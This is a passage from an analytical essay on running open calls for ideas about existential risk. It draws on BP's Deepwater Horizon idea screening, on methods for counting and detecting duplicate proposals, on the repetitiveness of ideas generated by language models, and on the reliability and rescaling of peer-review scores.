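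Some parts of a marker can be tested now. Engineers can measure how quickly a stone wears away, and researchers can show a pictograph to people from many cultures and ask what it means. An agency could take designs from anyone, as Andra did, and use these tests to reject the ones that fail. Someone would still have to guess how people 500 generations from now will read the remaining designs.

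## Very large public calls and what share of ideas was used

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and started a leak that poured oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP, the company responsible for the well, soon asked the public for ideas and received about 123,000, roughly 80,000 for stopping the leak and 43,000 for dealing with the spilled oil. Although the spill was not an existential risk, it shows what can happen to ideas after a panel approves them, because responders tested the ideas they liked best and published counts. They can find out in an afternoon whether a machine cleans a beach, while nobody will know for thousands of years whether a nuclear-waste marker works.

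### How responders sorted the ideas

The responders already had a procedure for screening offers. After a barge ran aground in Puerto Rico in 1994, vendors arrived at the command post with products they promised would fix everything, and officials formed a group to assess them. A later working group developed this approach into the Alternative Response Tools Evaluation System (ARTES), according to *During the Chaos of Oil Spills, Seeking a System to Test Potential* (2016), by the US ocean and weather agency, NOAA. In 2010, when BP's incident commander complained that he couldn't keep up with the offers, NOAA scientist Ed Levine suggested using ARTES.

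At first, one person logged the ideas for BP's oil cleanup that came in by phone and email. The Coast Guard and California's spill agency soon supplied a larger group. Mascarelli reported in *Tapping the crowd for technologies* that some 50 experts reviewed the ideas that got past the first readers. *BP's oil cleanup website raises 120,000 ideas*, in the engineering magazine PE, adds that BP had a testing group of 14.

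A set of slides from the responders, *Deepwater Horizon Response Alternative Response Technologies*, describes four stages of review:

1. In the preliminary evaluation, a reader either passed an idea on or rejected it as not possible, not feasible or already considered.
2. In classification, staff sorted the remaining ideas by type, such as skimmers (which collect floating oil) and sorbents (which soak it up). Later reviewers could send back an idea that was in the wrong category.
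3. In the technical review, a committee scored each idea against criteria for its type, checked the regulations and gave priority to whatever the operation needed most.
4. In field testing, a team tried the idea, recorded what it could and couldn't do, and reported to both the author and the commanders.

Ideas came from the website, BP's call centre, public meetings, politicians and responders, and all went into one database for tracking and scoring. People could look up the progress of the ideas they had submitted. The team also fixed serious flaws in some proposals and helped arrange environmental permits for others.

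An older worksheet for the same system, NOAA's *Alternative Response Tool* (2000), told reviewers to compare average scores only between similar technologies, and said that a score of 1 or 2 on any one factor would usually disqualify a proposal. This second rule stops a very effective but poisonous chemical from being selected for its high average score, but it can also eliminate a good idea with one fixable fault.

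### From 43,000 ideas to a few dozen

BP's manager for spill technology, Cortez (2012), in *Alternative Response Technologies*, gave counts for the spill ideas:

| Stage | Ideas | Share of spill ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 43,000 | 100% |
| Kept for a possible field test | 470 | 1.1%, or 1 in 91 |
| Tested or formally evaluated | 100 | 0.23%, or 1 in 430 |
| Recommended for use | 45 | 0.10%, or 1 in 960 |

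NOAA gives the same figures for the middle two stages but says that responders implemented about 30 ideas. The two final figures probably measure different things. Cortez and Rowe (2012) write in *Alternative Response Technologies* that the team recommended at least 45 ideas for use "as needed", and responders may never have needed some of them. If responders used 30 ideas, they used about one in 1,400.

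NOAA also counts from all 123,000 ideas, which lowers the yield to one in 4,100. But Cortez's breakdown shows that the 470 came from the spill ideas alone, and it has no matching figures for the well. A yield for the whole call would therefore mix a group with known results and a larger group without them. (PE and one of NOAA's photo captions also swap the totals for the two groups.)

The share of the public's ideas that succeeded was probably even lower than one in 960, because Cortez and Rowe's list of successes includes projects that were useful but are hardly evidence of what strangers send in. Among them are a sonar system from the Coast Guard's own research centre, the controlled burning of oil at sea, which responders had planned and practised before, and a project in which BP and General Motors turned used boom (floating barrier) into car parts.

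At the time of the responders' slides, the team had field-tested 56 ideas and recommended 23 of them (41%). The other 33 had passed three stages of review by people who knew the subject, but the team decided against them after testing. Some of these may have worked but not been worth the trouble. Others failed, for example a converted supertanker called *A Whale*, which did not perform as designed after its owners cut slits in its bow to take in oily water.

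A panel on existential risk has no fourth stage of testing for most plans. If it judged written proposals as well as the spill reviewers did, more than half of its shortlist could be ideas that a test would have eliminated, and nobody would know which ones.

### Why most ideas went no further

A manager told UPI that less than 1% of the ideas had any value. The rejected ideas were not necessarily worthless, since many were duplicates and others described products that already existed. Some were impractical, and a few were dangerous, including a suggestion to fire missiles at the wellhead from a submarine. Many people suggested soaking up the oil with human hair, feathers or foam pool noodles, but these did not work very well.

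Other ideas were good, but BP already had them. BP temporarily stopped the leak in July with a cap that its own engineers had devised. According to Federal News Network, which relays a report in USA Today, BP's Hunter Rowe said that hundreds if not thousands of people had sent in similar ideas. None of these would have raised the yield. A low yield can therefore mean that the public thinks much as the specialists do, rather than that it has nothing sensible to offer.

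The rejection letter didn't distinguish plans that were already under way from plans that broke the laws of physics. A copy posted on an engineering forum in June, in the thread *Deep Water Horizon Oil Leak in the Gulf* (2010), described the idea as "Already Considered/Planned, Not Feasible, or Not Possible", without saying which. Other forum members concluded that BP was sending automatic replies and not listening. The first readers had to sort rejected ideas into these categories anyway, so telling each author which one applied would have taken almost no extra work.

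BP also kept a separate database of over 57,000 entries for established products, services and equipment, which its logistics staff could search when they needed supplies. An offer of ordinary boats might have been more useful than most inventions, but it would not count towards the share of ideas used. A call on existential risk could keep a similar database for offers of skills, laboratories or data, which judges looking for ideas would otherwise discard.

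### Whether BP was really looking

Critics told Mascarelli that the appeal was little more than public relations. The most specific complaint came from Dwayne Spradlin, who ran the contest website InnoCentive. He had offered BP his network of some 200,000 problem solvers, and BP eventually replied that InnoCentive's agreements were "too complex and burdensome". Spradlin said that BP mainly wanted finished products from vendors and had released too little information, so his solvers had to work out for themselves what equipment was on the sea floor.

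BP denied that the process was closed. Spradlin had a service to sell, and InnoCentive's own unpaid challenge on the spill drew over 2,400 submissions. He said just under half of them were actual solutions. The list of successes still supports part of his complaint, because most of the items on it are machines or materials from companies that could supply them.

The claim that BP only wanted publicity is hard to defend for the clean-up, because BP would not have needed to test dozens of ideas in the field. It is more plausible for the well. BP collected 80,000 ideas from people who mostly couldn't see the problem in any detail, and the solution came from its own engineers. Even a sincere organiser should ask whether outsiders have enough information to help. In this case, an engineering drawing of the wellhead might have helped more than a larger website.

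### Outsiders with working machines

Several successful ideas came from other industries. The Sand Shark, a beach cleaner that could clear a mile a day, was adapted from a loader used in road maintenance. A distributor in Illinois saw large sand cleaners on the news and proposed a small one, made by a lawnmower company, for places the large ones couldn't reach. The Boom Blaster worked like a car wash and cleaned 600 feet of boom an hour, which mattered because responders had put out more than 13 million feet of it.

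These people resemble the successful outsiders on InnoCentive, who were often specialists in another field. They also had a working or nearly working machine, so BP could check their claims quickly.

They may have found room to contribute because the industry had neglected the subject. *Response/Clean-Up Technology Research & Development and the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, a staff draft from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, concluded that oil companies had spent little or nothing on research into cleaning up spills. The Coast Guard's research budget for spills had fallen from $5.6 million in 1993 to $500,000 a year. Responders used much the same technology as after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989. Once there was a buyer, the mayor of an Alabama beach town developed a useful sand cleaner, and BP ordered at least twenty.

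The actor Kevin Costner's company had a centrifuge for separating oil from water, based on a patent that was already 17 years old. Before the spill, it had struggled to interest spill-response companies in the machine, partly because the water that came out was not clean enough for federal rules. During the spill, officials waived that requirement and BP planned to deploy 32 of the machines.

Existential risk is also neglected, which is a reason to expect that outsiders could find gaps in the field. Drilling engineers had much more experience of controlling wells, and the public's best-known contribution on that problem repeated what the engineers already knew. But this compares only two problems within one spill, and outsiders also had a practical advantage on the clean-up, because anyone can look at an oily beach.

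### What crowding does to attention

Henning Piezunka and Linus Dahlander (2015), in *Distant Search, Narrow Attention*, studied organisations that invite suggestions from outside and found that those receiving many suggestions favour the familiar ones. This undermines a main argument for a large call, because the pool may contain more unusual ideas, but the volume of suggestions makes reviewers less likely to choose them.

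The spill only partly fits this pattern. The successful ideas came from sources unfamiliar to the oil industry, such as a lawnmower company, but they did familiar jobs that were easy to understand, such as sifting sand. A proposal that defined the problem differently would have had a harder time with a first reader who had hundreds more to get through. Crowding may also help explain why the Future Fund already knew most of the ideas it liked among nearly 1,000 entries, though the fund's closeness to its entrants would explain that too.

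### Other ways to handle a flood

Google's Project 10 to the 100th asked the public in 2008 for ideas that would help as many people as possible. Google received far more entries than it had prepared for, so it postponed its decision, combined entries into broad themes and let the public vote on the themes. The money eventually went to organisations whose work fitted the most popular ones.

Merging similar proposals into themes saves the judges from choosing between hundreds of them, but it discards the details that make one better than another. A theme such as "Improve education" is uncontroversial but too vague to carry out. Merging also makes the share of individual ideas used almost meaningless, since a grant made under a theme may not be based on any particular entry.

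Another approach is to ask submitters for more work at the start. In June 2010 the US government opened a second route for spill ideas, which required a white paper, a short technical proposal. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Deepwater Horizon Response Interagency Alternative Technology Assessment Program* (2010) reports that 4,006 papers arrived. Reviewers judged that 3,503 (87%) did not support the spill response. They sent 199 for immediate consideration and 48 for further evaluation, together 6.2% of the total. The other 256 were in a category that included withdrawn papers.

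BP's first screening kept only 1.1% of spill ideas, so the federal programme passed a share nearly six times as large. The extra work probably discouraged people with only a passing thought, but may also have discouraged some who had good ideas and no experience of writing proposals. The two programmes also used different standards, and ideas marked for "immediate consideration" were not necessarily used.

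In 2013, NASA requested ideas about asteroids in specific technical areas, such as ways to find them and change their paths, and discussed the most promising responses at a workshop. It received hundreds of responses, few enough for specialists to read properly. An asteroid strike is an existential risk, and engineers can test parts of a plan to deflect an asteroid, so this kind of request is a better model for most organisers than a website that accepts anything.

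The federal spill programme also involved a lot of correspondence, which organisers can easily forget to expect. Its staff handled over 21,000 letters and emails, more than five for every paper, and 250 or more reports, briefings and inquiries from Congress. At five minutes each, the letters and emails alone would take 1,750 hours. The Coast Guard still listed difficulty in communicating with the public among the programme's losses.

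### What a yield of one in a thousand costs

Whether a call that yields one useful idea per thousand submissions is workable depends on how much time reviewers spend on the rest. At two minutes per submission, finding one useful idea takes about 33 hours, and at half an hour it takes 500.

Screening ideas in stages saves reviewers' time. Suppose, for illustration, that first readers spent two minutes on each of the 43,000 spill ideas, experts spent five hours on each of the 470 that survived, and testers spent 40 hours on each of the last 100. The three stages would take about 1,400, 2,400 and 4,000 hours, or 7,800 in all. That is 173 hours for each of the 45 recommended ideas. Giving every idea five hours of expert attention would have taken 215,000 hours, more than a century of work for one person.

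For BP, 7,800 hours of review was very little work. The *On Scene Coordinator Report Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2011) records that 47,849 people were at work on the busiest day, so the whole review would have equalled about ten minutes of work from each of them. One machine that spared a few hundred of them from shovelling sand could save as many hours within days.

The same review would occupy a foundation with four employees for a year. Few people are qualified to judge plans for reducing existential risk, and they couldn't do research or make grants while they were reading. The money may be less of a problem. At $100 an hour, each recommended idea would cost about $17,000, which a foundation that spends millions on existential risk should gladly pay for a plan that works.

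Reducing the time spent on first readings would help less than the number of submissions suggests, because in the example they account for under a fifth of the hours. If a language model did all of them and used no staff time, each recommended idea would still take about 140 hours, since most of the work starts once an idea looks promising. The bigger benefit would be speed, which matters in an emergency. Even an excellent plan for capping BP's well was of little use once the well was capped. The U.S. government's *Suggestion site closure*, a notice on a federal website, said that officials would keep sorting through 120,000 ideas for possible future use even though they were no longer seeking new ones.

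The counts also leave out good ideas that reviewers missed, and a low yield makes these very hard to find. Suppose the first readers wrongly rejected another 45 useful spill ideas. About one in 950 of the roughly 42,500 rejects would then be useful. An organiser who gave a full review to 1,000 rejects drawn at random would expect to find one, and would have a 35% chance of finding none. At five hours each, these reviews would take 5,000 hours, more than the first reading and expert review took together.

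It would take fewer resources to check the ideas that were almost tested. The responders' slides list 160 that had advanced to technical review but had no field test planned. Since 41% of the ideas tested by then had earned a recommendation, testing a few of the 160 might well have found more worth recommending. But this check would miss any strange idea that a first reader had dismissed in two minutes.

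## How duplicate proposals are found and counted

Many of the 43,000 ideas that BP received for dealing with spilled oil were repeats, and a reviewer who recognises a repeat can skip most of the work of reviewing it. But an organiser who wants to count repeats first has to decide when two proposals are the same. Suppose a call on pandemics brings in three entries:

- **Respirators:** Governments should pay water and power companies to store reusable respirators, so that staff can keep working through a severe pandemic.
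- **Masks:** Every utility needs a locked cupboard of rubber masks with replaceable filters, for the operators who can't stay at home when a deadly virus spreads.
- **Lamps:** Governments should pay water and power companies to install germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, so that staff can keep working through a severe pandemic.

If the organiser compares wording, the entries on respirators and lamps are nearly identical and the one on masks is different. If the organiser compares mechanisms, respirators and masks are the same plan, because a reusable respirator is a rubber mask with replaceable filters. If the organiser compares only goals, all three are the same, since each would keep essential workers healthy.

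Comparing the wording of proposals catches copying, and comparing their goals shows what entrants worry about. Judges who have to choose a plan need to compare mechanisms, because respirators might work where lamps fail. Even then, people can disagree about whether two entries are duplicates. The entry on respirators specifies who should pay and the one on masks doesn't, and a funder might think that is the most important part.

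### How often people repeat one another

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, measured repetition in five sets of ideas, 1,368 in total, from students on innovation and product development courses. Many of the students were mid-career professionals, and most contributed five ideas without seeing anyone else's. Each idea was a title and usually a few sentences.

Kornish and Ulrich gave each rater a three-page list of about 80 ideas and asked them to group similar ideas, then identify any that were "identical or essentially identical". The raters decided what counted as "similar". The 230 lists overlapped, and each pair of ideas appeared on about four lists. Most raters needed 30 to 50 minutes, or roughly 150 hours in total. Comparing every pair within each set would have taken 2,500 hours, assuming about 200,000 pairs, three raters per pair and 15 seconds per judgement.

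Raters had very different standards. One put 49 ideas into a single "identical" group, so Kornish and Ulrich discarded the largest 5% of such groups. They counted two ideas as the same if at least 70% of the raters who saw both had grouped them together, and repeated the count with a looser threshold of 50%.

| Subject | Ideas | Distinct (70% rule) | Distinct (50% rule) | Estimated total, with 95% interval |
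|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ventures | 232 | 95% | 82% | 2,165 (1,205–3,704) |
| Web-based products | 249 | 96% | 87% | 2,735 (1,493–4,762) |
| Products for students, 2008 | 290 | 93% | 87% | 2,115 (1,333–3,333) |
| Products for students, 2009 | 286 | 93% | 81% | 2,056 (1,299–3,226) |
| Classroom technologies | 311 | 87% | 69% | 1,103 (806–1,493) |

There was little repetition under the 70% rule, even among students on the same course. Classroom technologies, the narrowest subject, had the most repetition. The last column shows the estimated number of distinct ideas there would be if similar people kept submitting forever.

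### Estimating how many ideas remain

The estimate comes from a method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish are in the next catch. Suppose one batch of submissions contains 200 distinct ideas, another contains 300, and 30 ideas are in both. A tenth of the larger batch is also in the smaller one, so the smaller batch probably holds about a tenth of all the ideas these people could have. The estimated total is 200 × 300 / 30, or 2,000.

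If T ideas are possible and each is equally likely to come up, n submissions should contain about T × (1 − e^(−n/T)) distinct ones. With T at 2,000, a pool of 1,000 submissions would contain about 787 distinct ideas and a pool of 4,000 about 1,729, so the extra 3,000 submissions would add only about 942 ideas. A pool of 43,000 would contain practically all 2,000 ideas and about 41,000 repeats.

Kornish and Ulrich used this formula to estimate T from single batches. For example, they found 271 distinct ideas among the 290 student products from 2008, which gives a T of 2,115.

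Popular ideas violate the assumption that every idea is equally likely. Suppose that 25 of the 30 ideas shared by the two batches are so obvious that they turn up in every batch. Without them, the batches contain 175 and 275 ideas and have only 5 in common, which suggests a total of about 9,600, though an estimate based on five matches is very rough. Popular ideas therefore make a pool look closer to exhausted than it is. When Kornish and Ulrich replaced the assumption with the frequencies they had observed, their estimates rose by only 4% to 10%, but a few hundred ideas provide little information about how rare the rarest ones are.

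The estimate can also be too high. If one batch comes from engineers and the other from artists, they may share few ideas because the two groups think differently. On a public forum, people who read earlier entries avoid repeating them, which has the same effect.

The total depends even more on what counts as the same idea. If I apply the formula using the 50% rule, the estimate for classroom technologies falls from 1,103 to about 400. Kornish and Ulrich also grouped ideas by the need they addressed, which reduced the estimate to 116. The figure of "one to two thousand ideas" therefore applies to only one level of detail, and it isn't a safe estimate for existential risk.

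An organiser can still use the method on a call's own entries. If 95 of the first 100 are distinct, the formula estimates a total of nearly 1,000 distinct ideas, and it may be worth extending the deadline. If only 65 are distinct, the estimate is about 107, so the organiser has already seen most of what these entrants would suggest and would do better to invite different people.

### Finding duplicates by machine

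Kornish and Ulrich found in trials that raters had trouble remembering the ideas on lists longer than about 85. For a larger pool, an organiser can use embeddings:

1. A program converts each entry into an embedding.
2. The program measures how close the embeddings are, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. A thousand entries make 499,500 pairs, which a computer can compare in seconds.
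3. The organiser sets a threshold, such as 0.8, and treats pairs above it as possible duplicates.
4. The program gathers linked entries into clusters.
5. A person or a language model reads the borderline pairs and decides.

A similarity threshold can miss real duplicates or merge different proposals. Suppose the program gives the respirator and lamp proposals a similarity of 0.9, because they share so many words, and gives the respirator and mask proposals, which are real duplicates, only 0.75. A threshold of 0.95 would miss the duplicate, and a threshold of 0.7 would merge all three. A threshold of 0.8 would merge respirators with lamps and still miss the duplicate. No threshold works here, so somebody has to read the entries.

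Wrongly merging two proposals usually does more harm than missing a duplicate, because it can remove a plan before any judge has seen it. It is therefore safer to use a low threshold for flagging possible duplicates and to merge them only after someone has compared the texts.

Clustering adds its own error, because a program that links A to B and B to C will group A with C even if they have nothing in common. Kornish and Ulrich had this problem with human ratings. A combined backpack and umbrella was in the same chain as a hands-free coffee sleeve, and under the 50% rule 71% of the classroom ideas fell into chains of more than five. They solved the problem by merging a group only when every pair in it matched.

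### A test on research proposals

A single embedding loses much of the detail in a long proposal. *PD³* (Bao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks new research proposals to the State Grid Corporation of China against earlier projects. It uses embeddings only to find the 30 closest projects, which it then divides into 15 overlapping groups of 20. For each group, several language-model agents each choose the five most relevant projects and debate their choices, and then another agent decides. Human reviewers receive the five projects with the most votes across all groups, along with a duplication score and the overlapping passages.

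Bao and colleagues tested the system on 331 projects. For each one, experts had already chosen the five most relevant other projects. The five that the system picked included an average of 2.2 of the experts' choices, compared with 1.9 for embeddings alone and 1.4 for the better of two word-matching methods. The debate therefore added only about a third of a match per project. The system found at least one of the experts' choices for 310 projects, and embeddings alone did so for 296.

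The system had a larger advantage in judging how serious the overlap was. When judging which of two proposals was more duplicative, it agreed with the majority of three experts 68% of the time. The best alternative method reached 59%, and guessing would give 50%.

In 2025, experts used the system on 442 new proposals and found that 41 (9.3%) largely duplicated earlier projects. Each check took three minutes and cost $1.34, whereas people had needed about an hour. Bao and colleagues say the system saved $13.44 million, which assumes that the company would otherwise have funded the duplicates. The count excludes any duplicates that both the system and the experts missed.

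An organiser of a call on existential risk needs a similar check against earlier work, because an idea can be unique among the submissions but already well known in the field. State Grid had a library of 833 past projects to search, but most organisers would have to build one from published papers and other funders' lists.

### Grouping by theme

The UK government's Consult tool groups texts more coarsely, by theme. It sorts responses to public consultations, some of which draw more than 100,000. A program drafts a list of themes, officials edit the list, and a language model assigns each response to one or more themes.

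The published tests use an F1 score, which is 1 when Consult and a reviewer assign exactly the same themes and falls when Consult adds a wrong theme or misses a right one. If a reviewer assigns three themes to a response and Consult assigns only two of them, the score for that response is 0.8.

The first live test of Consult used a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.76, and reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. Consult then sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, who scored 0.74 against each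 other.

In *Consult Evaluation* (2025), the Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, concludes that the tool is at least as good as a human process. The largest test covered a consultation on disability benefits, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 against each other.

This comparison favors Consult because the reviewers saw its answers and corrected them. Two people who separately correct the same draft will usually differ more from each other than from the draft. On responses from a campaign website, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers in one round and about 0.86 against a single reviewer in the next. This suggests that the score depends heavily on how people check the answers.

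In the Scottish test, Consult used the label "Other", for responses that fitted no theme, 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. This is the most important result for an open call, because someone looking for one unusual plan needs the entries that fit no theme. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". Makinson and colleagues note that reviewers sometimes used "Other" by mistake, or for negative comments that had no better place. Reviewers also said that most of the missing themes had been on a longer draft list. The errors matter less for a consultation, because officials mainly want to know which themes are most common, and those rankings hardly changed.

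In a press release about the Scottish test, the UK government said officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without reading every response, though they would still review the themes. An organiser of an open call should not copy this unless someone separately reads every submission that the tool labels as empty or unusual.

Sorting entries by theme can still make duplicates easier to find. If a tool sorts 1,000 entries into 20 themes of about 50, each list is short enough for one person to check by hand. This check will miss duplicates sorted into different themes, so it helps to also search the whole pool using embeddings.

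### Who gets the credit

After finding duplicates, an organiser has to decide whom to pay. Turchin's rule of paying the first person to post an idea is easy to apply, and it works reasonably well on a public thread, where people can see what others have posted. In a private call, entrants can't know whether someone has already submitted the same idea. The rule also rewards a hasty one-sentence entry over a careful plan submitted a day later.

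The Future Fund paid two entrants $5,000 each for ideas it expected to merge or choose between. Paying everyone in full is fair to people who worked independently, but it gets expensive if fifty people submit the same idea. If those fifty split one $5,000 prize, each gets $100, and anyone who enters under several names gets more. An organiser could instead pay most of the prize for the best-developed version and a small fixed sum to whoever proposed the idea first.

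Repetition can also count in an idea's favour. Kornish and Ulrich had 10 to 20 classmates rate each idea, then compared the ratings with the size of the idea's cluster. Ideas in larger clusters got significantly higher ratings in five of ten tests, and the other five showed no significant difference. The least similar ideas were therefore not generally the most valuable, and Kornish and Ulrich suggest that repetition may signal a strongly felt need.

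Repetition and ratings were very weakly related, with no correlation above 0.07. The students who rated the ideas came from the same group that produced them, so a shared interest in, say, dormitory storage could explain both the repetition and the ratings. The tests also concern typical ideas, so their results may not hold for the best idea, which is the one an open call depends on.

A shared need is good evidence that a product will sell, but much weaker evidence that a plan will prevent extinction. If fifty people propose growing food without sunlight, they may all have read the same article, or a campaign may have asked them to write in. The count would be stronger evidence if the entrants had clearly worked independently. For example, if five engineers from different industries arrive at the same way of converting a factory, their agreement is some evidence that the conversion is practical.

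### How repetitive machine-generated ideas are

Entrants who consult the same language model are not independent in this sense. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics in AI research. They listed the titles of earlier ideas in the prompt and instructed the model not to repeat them. Only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct at a similarity threshold of 0.8, which the researchers chose by inspecting pairs of ideas, and new ideas had almost stopped appearing by the end.

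The share of distinct ideas depends on how many the model has generated, so published figures are easy to misread. Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, used the same threshold with GPT-4o-mini and found that 69% of ideas were distinct. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 5%, because they generated only 100 ideas per topic with each method. If their filter compared all 100, the fish-counting formula gives a total of about 126 distinct ideas, no better than the earlier result. When the model criticised and revised its ideas four times, the distinct share rose to 86%, which implies a total of about 320.

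These totals are not comparable with Kornish and Ulrich's 2,000, because a cosine threshold and a vote among raters can give different results for the same pair of ideas. A direct comparison needs the same measure for people and machines. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) does this with five data sets, and the machine's ideas were more alike than the humans' in all five. The gap ranged from small to very large, and the models were GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old.

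*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) examines types of ideas rather than individual repeats. Models given the earlier papers behind human research ideas produced a narrower range of contributions than the human researchers had. The models mostly combined or synthesised existing work, and the pattern held across model families and scientific fields. Removing near-copies would not fix this, since a hundred distinct proposals can all be of the same type.

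The choice of measure also affects whether duplicates are noticed. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), which covers 45,000 ideas from ten models, uses both the average distance between all pairs of embeddings and the distance from each idea to its nearest neighbour. If 500 very different ideas each arrived twice, the average distance would hardly change, but every idea's nearest neighbour would be at distance zero. An organiser who looked only at the average would miss that half the pool was redundant.

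Before a call opens, an organiser could ask several popular models for a few hundred ideas each and keep the embeddings of those ideas. Counting the entries that lie close to one of them would show how much of the pool the organiser could have produced without a call. Such an entry may still be worth funding, particularly if the entrant has added details that the model's version lacked.

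## How people score and rank proposals

After an organiser has merged the duplicates, several hundred proposals may remain. The usual way to find the best ones is a rating scale, where each judge gives each proposal a number and the organiser ranks the proposals by their averages. Research funders have done this for decades and kept the scores, so there is much better evidence on ratings than on other methods, though most of the evidence on ratings is discouraging.

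### How much one rating is worth

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Reviewers scored the applications from 1 to 7. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. A reliability of 0.2 means that differences between the applications explain only a fifth of the variation in scores. The rest comes from who the reviewers were and how each one happened to read the application that day.

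Averaging several judges' scores makes the result more reliable, because independent mistakes partly cancel out. If one judge's scores have a reliability of c, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k judges' scores as k × c / (1 + (k − 1) × c). With c at 0.2, the average of five judges' scores has a reliability of 1 / 1.8, or about 0.56.

| Judges per proposal | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation with real quality |
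|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The last column is the square root of the reliability. It gives the highest possible correlation between scores and quality, and the actual correlation may be much lower. In a pool of 1,000 ideas whose quality follows a normal curve, the expected quality of the top-scored idea would be at most 1.45 standard deviations above average with one judge per idea and 2.4 with five.

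Researchers often treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability. To reach it, the Norwegian funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application, but they averaged fewer than five. Assigning 12 judges to each of 1,000 proposals would require 12,000 readings.

The formula also assumes judges make independent mistakes. *Organizational Selection of Innovation* (2024) uses a mathematical model to compare crowds of judges with three in-house experts. A large enough crowd beat the experts, whether the organiser counted votes, averaged scores or combined rankings. But when the judges' expertise overlapped, extra judges added little because their opinions were nearly identical. A sixth judge from the same department would therefore help less than the table shows.

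In the best-known test of disagreement, 43 reviewers assessed the same group of 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) found that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. Reviewers disagreed in their written comments as well as their scores.

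Discussion can bring reviewers on the same panel closer together while different panels still disagree about the same applications. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. A unanimous panel is therefore weak evidence that a proposal is good.

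These applications were all of high quality, and the NIH had eventually funded them. Judges find it harder to agree on the order of 25 good proposals than to separate good ones from hopeless ones, and an open call receives many hopeless ones. If the standard deviation of quality doubled and judges made errors of the same size, a reliability of 0.2 would rise to 0.5. Judges in an open call may therefore do fairly well at first and much worse as they approach the final choice.

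*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, by contrast, found high agreement among reviewers of proposals to a large European research programme, and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain it. But reviewers who give every proposal a high score will agree without ranking the proposals. The Norwegian funder whose reviewers disagreed least also had the lowest reliability, because its applications all received similar scores.

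### Correcting for harsh and lenient judges

Some judges give lower marks than others. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, tried to correct for this in 100&Change, a competition for a single $100 million grant. It opened in 2016 and accepted proposals on any problem, but only from organisations. According to Abt Associates' *Learning and Evaluation Final Report*, 801 of the 1,904 applications passed an administrative check. Five judges, drawn at random from a panel of about 400, then scored each of those on whether it was meaningful, verifiable, feasible and durable.

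The panel was too large and too scattered to meet and agree on what a 3 or a 4 meant, as the MacArthur Foundation explained. It held training webinars and rescaled the scores instead. The MacArthur Foundation's method amounts to three steps:

1. Subtract the judge's own average from the score.
2. Divide by the judge's standard deviation, which measures how widely that judge's scores are spread.
3. Multiply by the standard deviation of all the judges' scores, and add their average.

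Suppose a harsh judge's scores average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the judge gives a proposal 2.5. That is two standard deviations above the judge's average. If the whole panel's scores average 3, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the proposal's rescaled score is 3 + 2 × 0.8, or 4.6. If a generous judge whose scores average 4.5 gives another proposal 4.5, its rescaled score is 3, because 4.5 is only average for that judge.

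Correcting scores for each judge's harshness is less reliable when judges read few proposals. The MacArthur Foundation asked judges to read at least 10, and some read fewer. If a judge happens to get ten excellent proposals, the high scores will look like generosity, and the correction will lower them all. With ten proposals per judge, the correction adds more error than it removes unless harshness varies between judges by at least a third as much as one judge's scores vary between proposals. An organiser can compromise by subtracting only part of the difference between a judge's average and the overall average, and a larger part for judges who have read more.

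Differences in judges' harshness matter more on some panels than on others. In the Norwegian data, removing all of these differences would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) found that differences between judges at an American medical school explained 19% of the variation in scores, or about 13% after allowing for chance, which is enough to make rescaling worthwhile. An organiser can calculate the same figure before deciding whether to rescale.

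Pier's team also found that judges used the scale differently. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes a researcher who was surprised that each reviewer scored consistently but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. Rescaling the scores can help with this, but not with disagreement about what the weaknesses are.

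Rescaling works best when judges receive proposals at random. If one judge reads all the biosecurity proposals, and those are the best in the pool, rescaling removes their advantage. But 100&Change's highest-scoring applicants complained most about random assignment, because it gave them judges who did not know their subject.

Other applicants thought one hostile judge had ruined their chances. A proposal with four scores of 4.5 and one of 1.0 averages 3.8, so it ranks below a proposal with five scores of 4.0. Using the median score would remove the problem, but the hostile judge may be the only one who noticed a fatal flaw. One applicant suggested making judges with outlying scores justify their comments, which seems better than ignoring those judges.

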